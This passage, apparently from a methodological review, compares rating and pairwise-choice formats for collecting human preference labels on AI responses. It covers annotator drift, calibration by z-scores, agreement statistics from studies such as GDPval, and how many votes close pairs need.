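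The other attributes also added little in training. The HelpSteer2 reward model trained on all five attributes did no better overall than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

Attributes that conflict are more useful. Wu and colleagues found that rewarding relevance made answers shorter and less complete, and rewarding completeness did the reverse. By changing the weight on relevance, they could set the average answer length anywhere from 75 to 110 without collecting new labels. A set of overall choices reflects a single balance between these qualities, so a developer who wants a different balance would have to ask annotators again.

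A project can measure a halo effect by having different people rate different attributes. If correctness and helpfulness correlate less strongly when different people rate them than when one person rates both, part of the correlation comes from the annotator. In the worked example, a second rating then takes 108 seconds instead of 8 because another person has to read the response, so this method makes sense only for a small sample.

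## How annotators' standards differ and shift over time

If one annotator rates a response 3 and another rates it 4, the first may have noticed a fault that the second missed, or may be stricter. Some but not all of these differences disappear when annotators choose between two responses instead of rating them.

### Four reasons for different scores

Even careful annotators can give different scores. Some are more lenient than others, and some give many extreme scores while others use only a few in the middle of the scale. An annotator's standards can also drift over time, and people can want different things from a response. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" for plausible differences between labels, because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both hold.

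Suppose response A is accurate but curt, and response B is friendly but contains a small error. The scores in this table are invented.

| Annotator | Score for A | Score for B | Induced preference | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 4 | 3 | A | A |
| Lenient | 5 | 4 | A | A |
| Stretches the scale | 5 | 2 | A | A |
| Squeezes the scale | 3 | 3 | Tie | A |
| Became two points stricter after rating B | 2 | 3 | B | A |
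| Cares most about friendliness | 3 | 4 | B | B |

Leniency doesn't distort the comparison here because each annotator rated both responses. When an annotator uses only a narrow range of the scale, the ratings hide a real preference, which a direct choice between the responses reveals. The fifth annotator rated B weeks before A, and their standard shifted in between, so their ratings reverse their actual preference. When they see both responses together, they apply the same standard to each.

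The last annotator prefers B in either format. That preference is useful if the developer wants to know what users like, but it is a mistake if the guidelines put accuracy first.

Pairwise choices remove the effect of annotators becoming stricter or more lenient over time, but not the effect of changes in what they value. An annotator who comes to care more about accuracy after a month will choose differently. Asking annotators to rate how strongly they prefer a response also brings back differences in how they use a scale, which may have happened between the companies that labelled HelpSteer3.

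### Four graders over ten weeks

*Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (Beckman, Burke and colleagues, 2024) measured how graders' standards changed over weeks. Four undergraduates and an instructor scored written answers to four statistics questions as 0, 1 or 2. Each scoring exercise covered 63 students. On day 1, the graders had only a model solution and spoken advice. They then trained for a week and used a detailed rubric from day 5. In week 10, they scored the day 5 answers again.

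The table gives quadratic-weighted kappas, most with a margin of error of about 0.1 either way.

| Grader | With instructor, day 1 | With instructor, day 5 | With instructor, week 10 | With own scores, day 5 to week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| F | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| G | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| H | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Instructor | – | – | – | 0.82 |

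Three graders improved in the first week and kept their gains. Grader H, the most experienced, began with the highest agreement and did not improve. The graders received the training and the better rubric at the same time, so the study can't show which change helped.

Grader E agreed with the instructor about equally well on day 5 and in week 10, even though the grader changed many individual scores in between.

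The last column helps separate inconsistency from different standards. If we treat kappa as a correlation, inconsistency limits the agreement between two people to roughly the square root of the product of their self-agreements. The limit with the instructor is √(0.74 × 0.82), or 0.78, for grader F and 0.74 for grader G. Both graders had reached their limits by week 10, so their remaining disagreements with the instructor look like inconsistency. Graders E and H each fell 0.10 short of their limits, which may reflect a difference in standards, although the margins of error are about as large.

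Graders' leniency also changed over time. On one question, grader H gave the lowest average score on day 1 and the highest on day 5, while grader E went from highest to lowest. Correcting for leniency based on day 1 would have made the day 5 scores worse. The new rubric may have caused the reversal. If so, a project should recalculate such corrections whenever it revises its guidelines.

Some graders said that on day 1 they often judged an answer by comparing it with ones they had already scored. They did this less once they had a rubric. So without a rubric, a rating is partly a comparison with recent answers, and the grader's standard can shift with the quality of those answers.

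### Within a session and between days

In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people judged chatbot responses to 100 prompts, either as text or as audio. Each person judged up to 20 pairs in a session. They rated both responses on a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't display the number, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

Average ratings showed no trend over the session, although people worked faster as they went on. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that sessions of up to an hour are viable, but 20 text pairs took only about 26 minutes, at an average of 79 seconds each, and 20 audio pairs took about 45 minutes. A steady average rules out growing leniency or strictness, but it would not reveal someone who began to answer at random around the same average.

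The study also estimated how many raters a project needs. The reliability of one person's rating was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Three or four raters gave moderate reliability (usually defined as at least 0.5). About nine gave 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, just below the usual cut-off of 0.75 for "good". These figures are based on ratings of all 200 responses and include differences in quality between prompts, so they may not apply to differences between two responses to the same prompt.

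An annotator's standards may shift more between days than within a session. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled whether sentences from research papers were annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of sentences from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch.

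*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. But annotators spread their work over more days in later batches, so tiredness with the project could explain part of the gap.

A change of annotators can look like a drift in standards. In the third round of annotation for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement fell to 39%. A new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two who returned. Projects should therefore track each annotator's ratings as well as the panel's average.

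Annotators' standards can also drift because they are learning the task. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in 30 dialogues. After two weeks of labelling about 175 other dialogues, they labelled the first 30 again. The total number of labels hardly changed (1,821 and 1,816), but on average annotators kept only 65% of their labels for each technique. They kept about 75% for flattery but 41% for the vaguer category "liking". Language models did slightly better at the task when given the later labels as examples instead of the earlier ones, which suggests that some of the changes were improvements.

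In that study, annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels had an alpha of 0.442, compared with about 0.32 between annotators. Because self-agreement was so low, much of the disagreement between annotators is probably due to inconsistency rather than different values.

### The same people in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked whether disagreement comes mainly from the item, the annotator or the format. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses, with two students per pair. Each student rated the responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, picked the better response in each pair or marked neither as better.

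| Agreement between two annotators | Direct choices | Induced preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 59% | 54% |
| No opposite preferences | 81% | 86% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Pairwise comparisons had almost no advantage over ratings here, unlike in PPAINT, where the same experts also used both formats. The students had deliberately vague instructions about what "quality" meant, so differences in values probably caused much of the disagreement in both formats.

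How much people disagreed on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with how much they disagreed on it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that the format matters more. But disagreement between two annotators is a very noisy measure of how disputed an item is, so the correlation could be low even if format had no effect. Their annotator comparison was between people and language models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about differences between people.

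Each student's choices matched their own induced preferences for 60% of pairs, hardly more than the 59% agreement between two students making direct choices. As with Bansal and colleagues' crowd workers, nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the effect of the format can't be separated from ordinary inconsistency.

Measuring drift also requires repeated items. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured long-run drift in both ratings and choices on the same model responses. Beckman and colleagues and Markiewicz and colleagues repeated items after weeks but did not collect choices, while Broukhim and colleagues collected both formats in a single session. It is reasonable to expect choices to drift less than ratings, since they don't depend on an annotator's strictness, but none of these studies has shown this.

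### Habits that affect choices

People who choose between responses also have habits that distort their labels, such as favouring a response because of its position. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, people received the responses one after the other and rated the second about 2.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, with a similar bias for text and audio. The bias affected ratings too, but a few points matter most when someone has to choose between two similar responses.

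Annotators can choose one position more often without being biased, if the responses shown there are better. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study chose the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. They also gave the first responses higher scores when rating each response singly, so those responses were probably better. Randomly swapping the order tests for bias more directly. It also makes the bias cancel out on average, but it lowers agreement, because annotators who lean towards the second position will favour different responses when they see different orders.

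Annotators also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas written by AI systems. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of comparisons, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Removing the tie option would hide this disagreement, because annotators who see no difference between the ideas would have to guess.

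The threshold for declaring a winner can depend on whether people hear or read the responses. When listeners in the audio study picked a winner, their ratings of the two responses differed by 28 points on average, compared with 42 points for readers. A rule that turns ratings into preferences only above a fixed gap would therefore affect the two groups differently.

None of these studies measured each annotator's threshold for "much better". A project could estimate it by giving all annotators the same set of pairs and comparing how often each uses the label. Dropping the strength labels would avoid the problem of differing thresholds but lose useful information, because people repeat strong preferences more reliably than slight ones.

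### Reference examples and repeated items

Annotators can keep their standards steadier by studying responses with agreed scores before they start and going back to them as they work. The evidence that this helps is indirect, because none of the studies here compared annotators with and without reference examples. Beckman's graders agreed more with the instructor after training, but they also had a better rubric. The painting experts had reference paintings, but their average scores still differed by more than a point.

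To check whether an annotator's standards have shifted, which reference examples don't show, a project can mix items the annotator has already labelled into later batches without telling them. If the new scores are lower on average than the original ones, the annotator has become stricter. If scores have moved in both directions by similar amounts, the annotator is inconsistent but not drifting.

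When annotators judge a pair a second time, reversing the order helps reveal a preference for one position, which shows up as a changed choice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order of repeated pairs when collecting ratings of how similar two responses were, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale.

A small set of repeats can miss drift, especially for a rare label, which needs many more repeats than a common one. The two annotators who labelled annoying sentences each saw 80 hidden repeats, and kept their original label on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels had risen from 5.6% to 10.0%, but on the repeats that annotator changed only two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few to confirm or rule out a shift.

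Repeated ratings can also show why labels change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) classified 44 cases in which people gave different scores to identical responses in PRISM, the dataset that Broukhim and colleagues used. Only one case looked like a genuine change of preference. In another, an annotator gave a response that merely repeated the prompt 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, probably because they had not read it carefully the first time.

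*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines an annotator's self-agreement and agreement with others into one reliability score. A project can choose how much weight to give each. Self-agreement deserves more weight where people may reasonably want different things, because scoring agreement with others penalises anyone with a consistent minority view.

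### The same raters for every response

A project that compares several models can also reduce the effect of annotators' different standards by how it assigns work. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with translations from 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. Three professional translators had marked errors in every output, so the team could simulate many smaller studies by sampling from the translators' scores. The team called a method stable if a second study put the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference.

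If different people judge different systems' outputs for the same document, one system may lose points only because a strict translator rated it. Having the same person judge all the outputs for a given document avoids this. Compared with unrestricted assignment, it roughly doubled stability for English to German and greatly improved it for English to Chinese. This method adds no judgments, and annotators don't have to see the outputs side by side.

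Riley and colleagues also found that, on a fixed budget, collecting one judgment per document gave more stable rankings than collecting two per document on half as many documents. Their goal was to rank systems, however, and a developer who trains a reward model on individual pairs may still need several annotators per pair.

Riley and colleagues recommend giving all raters an equal share of the work, but the evidence conflicts. Equal shares made the English-to-German rankings more stable and the English-to-Chinese rankings less stable, which they attribute to noisier judgments of single documents in the Chinese data.

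### Adjusting scores for each annotator

After collecting ratings, a project can adjust them with z-scores:

z = (score − annotator's mean) / annotator's standard deviation

Suppose three annotators rate the same three responses. A strict one gives 1, 2 and 3, a lenient one gives 3, 4 and 5, and one who uses more of the scale gives 1, 3 and 5. After subtracting each annotator's mean and dividing by their standard deviation, all three sets of scores become −1.2, 0 and 1.2.

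In Riley and colleagues' simulations, converting each annotator's scores to z-scores generally made rankings more stable. The gain was modest when the same person judged all outputs for a document and the work was evenly shared, and larger otherwise, so the adjustment mainly helps when work is poorly assigned.

The adjustment assumes that annotators received responses of similar quality. If one annotator happened to rate only excellent responses, the adjustment would make those responses look average. It also needs enough scores from each annotator. With five scores and a standard deviation of 1, an annotator's mean has a standard error of 0.45, so the adjustment could add more error than it removes. John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that adjusting reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

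Z-scores calculated over a whole project don't correct drift, because they use one mean for both an annotator's strict and lenient periods. Calculating them separately for each week would help if each week's responses were a random sample.

### What scores are worth without any calibration

Z-scores also assume that annotators differ only in leniency and in how widely they spread their scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, asked whether scores are useful without such assumptions. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer may distort the true values in any way that preserves their order. Since neither has seen both items, their rankings contain no information, and it seems that one can only guess which item is better and be right half the time.

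When two reviewers each score a different item, always picking the item with the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing which is better. If one reviewer's scores are all between 0 and 1 and the other's are all between 1 and 2, the lenient reviewer's item always gets picked, and if items are assigned at random, that choice is right only half the time. Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Comparing the average or median scores of two separate groups of reviewers isn't guaranteed to beat guessing either, however large the groups.

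Their solution is to pick the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores:

probability = (1 + w) / 2, where w can be gap / (1 + gap)

Suppose the items' true values are 0.8 and 0.3. One reviewer reports true values and the other adds 1.

| Who scores the better item | Score of better item | Score of worse item | Gap | Chance of picking the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
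| Accurate reviewer | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Lenient reviewer | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 80% |

The average is 57%, which is better than guessing. The rule works because the gap is larger when the lenient reviewer has the better item, so it is more likely to follow the scores when they are right. Wang and Shah proved that the rule beats guessing for any distortion that preserves order. They extended the result to ranking many items from reviewers who each score a pair. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, a method that uses the scores beats any method that uses only the rankings.

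The improvement can be small, and the rule can lower accuracy when the reviewers are accurate. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the rule was right about 54% of the time. With two accurate reviewers, it was right only a little over 60% of the time, while picking the higher score would always have been right.

The theorem also assumes that people's scores match how they would rank the items if asked directly. Wang and Shah note that this may fail in quick crowdsourced tasks, as it did in the Mechanical Turk experiments. When comparing two responses to one prompt, a developer gains far more by having the same annotator judge both.

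## Pairs in which both responses are strong

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work by AI models with work by other professionals. OpenAI's benchmark covers 44 occupations, from nurses to film editors. In one task, the concierge of a private golf club has to write an illustrated procedure for handling reservations. OpenAI made 220 tasks public, and these take a professional nearly seven hours each on average. To grade them, professionals from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then compared unlabelled deliverables and gave written reasons for their choices.

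Each comparison took over an hour, and the average was 109 minutes when a grader judged a task for the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues value those 109 minutes at $86, based on median wages. Three graders judged each of a model's deliverables. Two human graders agreed 70.8% of the time, while an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with a human grader 65.7% of the time.

### Ties and chance in the 71%

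Graders could declare a tie. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two verdicts is

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

When one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, they therefore get half credit for agreement. An average of 70.8% could mean that graders never declared ties and picked opposite winners in 29% of pairs. It could also mean that they gave the same verdict on 50% of pairs, picked opposite winners in 8%, and split between a tie and a winner in the other 42%. The disagreement is much less serious in the second case.

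Chance agreement also depends on how often the model wins. The table uses GDPval's published win rates and ignores ties.

| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% |

Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the least capable models. They explain that graders can more easily tell these models' work from a professional's, which is plausible, but chance agreement alone would produce the same pattern. They did not report kappa or alpha because their verdicts have three ordered values, although weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle ordered labels. If chance agreement was between 52% and 57% overall, the observed agreement of 70.8% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, about the same as for the art experts who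 compared paintings.

The automated grader agreed with the experts on 65.7% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 70.8%. Two experts who are each right 82% of the time, with independent errors and no ties, agree on about 71% of pairs, but a perfect grader would agree with either of them on 82%. On these assumptions, the automated grader was right about 74% of the time, so it trailed the experts by eight points in accuracy, compared with five in agreement.

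The 2026 ICLR paper by Patwardhan and colleagues repeats both agreement figures. A 2026 poster for *GDPval* reports newer results, in which several models win or tie more than half of their comparisons with professionals and the best does so in about 74%. The 71% agreement figure comes from grading the 2025 models, most of which lost more often than they won.

A model with a win rate near 50% could win half its pairs easily and lose the rest badly, so the win rate doesn't show whether individual pairs are close. Other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They judged its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, acceptable but weaker than the professional's in nearly half, and better than the professional's in 23%. Many losses were therefore choices between two usable pieces of work. The option for reversing a verdict was worded as disagreement with the original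 grader, so the reviewers probably knew that GPT-5 had lost, which may have made them less willing to reverse the result.

### People repeat slight preferences less often

In a study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro or Claude-Opus-5 answered each question twice, once with notes about the person and once without. Participants could rate either response much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

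| First verdict | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Slight preferences are unreliable, but they still carry some information. The 58.6% should be compared with about 41% rather than 50%, because people who changed their verdict to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent. Ties made up 18% of judgments in the main study, and someone answering at random with that share of ties would pick the same response again about 41% of the time.

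The 15-point gap in repeat rate between strong and slight preferences is uncertain because there were so few repeats, and its rough 95% confidence interval is −7 to 37 points. Strong preferences also made up 61% of preferences in the repeated pairs, compared with 43% in the main study. Weighting the repeat rates for strong and slight preferences by their shares in the main study gives an overall repeat rate of about 65%.

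An AI evaluator had chosen these pairs for each participant, picking the 15 out of 100 whose responses differed most because of the notes. People would probably repeat their choices less often if the two responses said nearly the same thing.

Slight preferences were less consistent, so the team trained and tested its reward model only on the 291 of 821 judgments that rated one response "much better". The model predicted 72.8% of these preferences. This doesn't show how well it would rank close pairs, which developers of strong models need it to do.

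### Agreement against weak and strong opponents

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to practise dementia care conversations with students. Six caregivers and four other experts compared its responses with those of other models. Each of the 400 pairs was judged by three of the ten, who could declare a tie.

Agreement among people, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.78 when the opponent was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model without special training, but only 0.43 when it was GPT-5.4. Over all pairs, it was 0.52. Song, Wu and colleagues also compared the human majority with verdicts derived from an AI judge's scores and found a kappa of 0.64.

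The drop in kappa from 0.78 to 0.43 is better evidence than GDPval's percentages, because lopsided votes tend to lower kappa. If 85% of votes had favoured the trained agent over Qwen, with the rest split evenly between Qwen and ties, annotators would have needed to agree about 94% of the time to reach 0.78.

The AI judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, suggest why GPT-5.4 was the harder opponent:

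| Model | Quality of care | Quality of dialogue | Kappa among people, against the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 0.82 | 0.83 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Qwen was worse on both qualities, so annotators did not have to decide which mattered more. GPT-5.4 was worse at care but just as good at dialogue. In their written reasons for these pairs, some annotators gave more weight to natural conversation, and others to calming the patient and making safe progress with the care task. The lower kappa therefore reflects different priorities as well as small differences in quality.

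### When both responses get the top score

Ratings also produce many ties when both responses are strong. Suppose an annotator gives 80% of strong responses a 5 and the rest a 4. If the two scores in a pair are independent, they will be equal 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), making the induced preference a tie. If the annotator used all five scores equally often, only 20% of pairs would tie. The annotator may still prefer one of two equally rated responses, as HelpSteer2's annotators often did, but the scores don't record that preference.

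Agreement falls even if annotators are as careful as before. For scores on an open-ended scale, the reliability of one annotator is

reliability = variance in quality / (variance in quality + variance of errors)

Suppose an annotator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability of a single rating is 1 / 1.49, or 0.67. If all the responses are good and their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, the reliability is 0.16 / 0.65, or 0.25. Raising the reliability to 0.80 by averaging ratings would take two annotators in the first case and 13 in the second, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

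Experts' ratings of human counselling sessions show a similar effect. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) gives agreement for two sets of sessions, each with its own group of experts:

| Agreement between experts | Six sessions of similar quality | 24 more varied sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 42% | 47% |
| Within one point | 94% | 97% |
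| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.52 |

The experts' scores were about equally close in both sets, but alpha was less than half as high in the set where the sessions varied little. The researchers attribute the low value to this narrow range. The comparison is only an illustration, because six sessions are very few and the experts and rating forms differed between the sets.

A low alpha can also come mainly from one rater. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring student answers, calculated alpha for each pair of raters and found that some of the low values involved the same person. A project with bunched scores can make the same check before concluding that the whole panel disagrees.

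Low agreement on strong work may also reflect real differences of opinion. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), experts rated key steps in making complex molecules, some proposed by the AI system SynthEx and some taken from published research. Alpha was lowest for elegance (0.13) and overall quality (0.17), and slightly higher for feasibility (0.23) and strategic value (0.24). On every attribute, at least one of the ten raters preferred the source that the pooled ratings ranked lower. A narrow range of scores could explain the low alphas, but not a rater who consistently favours the other source. Each person gave a limited number of ratings, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

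Adding annotators does not help if they all give both responses a 5. A developer can reserve the top score for exceptional work or use a finer scale, but may need to change the scale again as models improve. Pairwise comparisons avoid this ceiling because the developer can switch to a stronger baseline. Patwardhan and colleagues give this as a reason for using win rates, since a stronger model can replace the professionals as the baseline once models beat them. But a stronger baseline also makes the pairs closer, so they need more votes.

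### The number of votes a close pair needs

Suppose one response is better and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. The number of votes needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time is approximately

n = 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

The denominator is the square of the annotators' advantage over guessing, so halving that advantage roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The table gives the cost for a pair of chatbot responses that takes a minute to judge and for a pair of professional deliverables at GDPval's $86 per comparison.

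| p | Votes needed | Chatbot pair | Professional deliverables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7 | 7 minutes | $600 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 15 minutes | $1,300 |
| 0.60 | about 65 | 65 minutes | $5,600 |
| 0.55 | about 270 | 4.5 hours | $23,200 |

At 109 minutes each, 270 comparisons of professional work would take about 490 hours. Graders would get faster if they judged several deliverables for the same task, but not by enough to make 270 comparisons practical. With three graders per deliverable, as in GDPval, the majority would be right 78% of the time if each grader had a 70% chance of being right, and 57% of the time if each had a 55% chance.

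Both values of p are realistic. If people have a settled preference and each judgment matches it with probability p, two judgments match each other with probability p² + (1 − p)². The repeat rate of 58.6% for slight preferences implies a p of about 0.71, and the 73.9% for strong preferences implies about 0.85. These values are rough because some people switched to a tie. They also measure each person's consistency with themselves, so a panel's p will be lower if its members have different preferences. In *JudgmentBench*, the estimate for attorneys choosing between excellent and good drafts of equal length was 54.6%, which would require over 300 votes.

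A project can save votes by stopping once one response is far enough ahead. At a p of 0.70, stopping at a lead of four takes about nine votes on average and gives the right answer 97% of the time. At 0.55, the same rule takes about 15 votes but is right only 69% of the time. Closer pairs need a larger lead for similar accuracy. At 0.55, a lead of 15 gives 95% accuracy after an average of about 136 votes. But nobody knows p beforehand, and a pair that looks settled after a few votes may be a close one that started unevenly.

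As with translation systems, ranking two models takes far fewer votes per pair than labelling each pair reliably. *WorkFactory* (2026) includes a rerun of GDPval-AA, a version of the GDPval benchmark in which an AI model judges the pairs. The top two models had Elo ratings of 1612 and 1565, which implies that the better one would win only about 57% of their comparisons, but their confidence intervals didn't overlap. A developer choosing which model to release can therefore get a clear answer even when the individual pairs are uncertain.

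### Equal responses, or different strengths

The calculation assumes that one response is better. If two responses are equally good, p is 0.50 and there is no better response to identify, but an odd number of forced choices will still give one of them a majority. With 15 votes on such a pair, one response will get at least 11 about 12% of the time.

Votes can also split evenly when the responses are good in different ways. Suppose one answer to a medical question is thorough, and the other is brief and easy to follow. Half the annotators may strongly prefer the first, and half the second. More votes would measure the split more precisely, but the choice of which answer to train on would still depend on what the developer wants.

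A forced choice gives nearly the same result in both cases, but other labels can distinguish them:

| Label collected | Responses with no real difference | Responses with different strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices from many people | Near 50–50 | Near 50–50 |
| The same person's choice, repeated | Often changes | Mostly stays the same |
| Choices with a tie option | Mostly ties | Few ties, with votes for both sides |
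| Attribute ratings | No consistent gap | Each response is higher on some attribute |
| Written reasons | Minor points that vary | Clear strengths, weighed differently |

In the study of ChatGPT users, people often cared which response they got, but neither kind was generally better. With ordinary instructions for using the notes, preferences were split almost evenly: people preferred the response written with the notes in 38.7% of cases and the one written without them in 41.9%, and the other 19.4% were ties. Across all the study's instructions, when people preferred one response, they rated it "much better" 43% of the time. Each person judged their own questions, so these figures describe a split across many pairs rather than disagreement over one.

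### What ties, ratings and reasons add

A tie option is most useful when the responses are equally good, because it lets a project stop paying for more votes on them. It is less informative when they have different strengths, since annotators may choose it if they see no difference or if they can't decide which strength matters more. Offering "equally good, no important difference" and "each better in some way" as separate options would distinguish these cases.

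Projects can also create false ties when they combine votes. In the dementia study, a pair counted as a tie when all three votes were ties, but also when each response got one vote and the third vote was a tie. Such splits were rare there, but they show that annotators disagreed, not that the responses were equally good. Projects can avoid this problem by keeping the individual votes.

Deriving ties from rating gaps requires a threshold, and the choice affects the results. Song, Wu and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the AI judge's care scores differed by 0.05 or less. They chose 0.05 because it was the median gap among pairs that people had called ties, so about half of those pairs exceeded it. The judge's results differed from people's on 75 pairs. In 51 of these, people had called a tie but the judge's scores gave one response a narrow win because of the threshold. In the other 24,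 people and the judge picked opposite winners.

Attribute ratings are much more useful when two responses have different strengths than when they are equal, where the ratings do little more than confirm that neither has a hidden weakness. If an annotator gives one response 5 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, and the other 3 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, the ratings record a trade-off that a single choice would not. The developer can then weight the attributes the same way for every pair. This works only if the scores are not all at the top of the scale, so it helps to have annotators rate both responses side by side and say which is better on each attribute.

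Written reasons can reveal strengths that nobody thought to include as an attribute. Patwardhan and colleagues found from the graders' justifications that 5.1% of GPT-5's deliverables and 2.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's had broken formatting, while factual errors were about equally rare in both (2.2% and 2.7%). Win rates alone would not have revealed the formatting problem, which a developer could fix without changing how the model reasons.

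Sorting free text into categories introduces its own errors. The first version of the GDPval paper reports that GPT-5 had the fewest problems following instructions, but in the detailed breakdown for the 2026 version, the four kinds of instruction error add up to 10.0% for GPT-5 and 8.5% for Claude. A more structured form could reduce this uncertainty. In *WorkFactory*, the AI judge has to name the criterion behind each decisive difference, say which submission is better on it and point to evidence in both. Human annotators could fill in the same three fields, and a reviewer could check the evidence without interpreting a paragraph of explanation.

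Annotators agree much more on specific factual checks than on choices between whole deliverables. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts marked rubric criteria on things like computed values and required fields as passed or failed. Under GDPval's agreement formula, the experts agreed 99.8% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.996. These checks can expose a mistake in one of two polished responses, which may be enough to settle the choice, but if both responses pass every check, an annotator still has to choose between them.

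## Reliable information per hour in each format

For any pair of responses, the better format is the one that measures the difference in quality more precisely for the time it takes. A short calculation combines the two.

### Two ratings against one choice

Suppose two responses differ in quality by Δ points, and each rating is the true quality plus random noise with standard deviation s. If we ignore rounding for now, subtracting one rating from the other gives an estimate of Δ. The variance of this estimate is 2s² because both ratings contribute noise.

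In the Thurstone model of a direct choice, the annotator picks response A if Δ plus noise with a standard deviation of c is positive. The probability of this is Φ(Δ/c), with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution. One choice can't show how large Δ is, but the share of annotators who pick A can. Fisher information measures how precisely: with many independent labels, the variance of the best estimate is one divided by their total information. One choice has Fisher information about Δ of

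φ(Δ/c)² / (c² × Φ(Δ/c) × (1 − Φ(Δ/c)))

where φ is the height of the normal curve. For nearly equal responses, φ is 1/√(2π) and Φ is 1/2, so the information is 2/(πc²). Each choice is then worth as much as a measurement of Δ with a variance of πc²/2, or about 1.57c².

If both formats take the same time per pair, choosing is better when 1.57c² is less than 2s², that is, when c is below about 1.13s. Shah and colleagues' theorem, which covers whole sets of items, places the break-even point only within a very wide range.

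People might choose by scoring both responses in their heads and picking the higher score. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes Thurstone's model this way, with observers assigning each item a quality value that varies randomly around the true one. The noise variances of the two items then add up, as in the formula in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), so c² equals 2s² and a choice keeps only 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the two ratings. The other 36% is lost because the annotator senses how large the gap is but reports only its direction. Choosing therefore yields more information per hour only if it is faster than rating both responses or if direct comparison is less noisy than scoring twice.

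### Adding time

Let t_c be the time to choose and t_r the time to rate both responses. Choosing gives more information per hour when

(t_c / t_r) × (c² / 2s²) < 0.64

The first factor is the relative time. The second is the relative noise, which is 1 if people choose between two items by scoring each one in their heads.

The table shows two invented cases with s = 0.7 points. The times come from the earlier example of short and long texts with one overall rating per response. The last four rows show what is needed to estimate Δ with a standard error of 0.2 points.

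| | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Time to rate both | 26 s | 216 s |
| Time to choose | 18 s | 208 s |
| Noise of a choice (c) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
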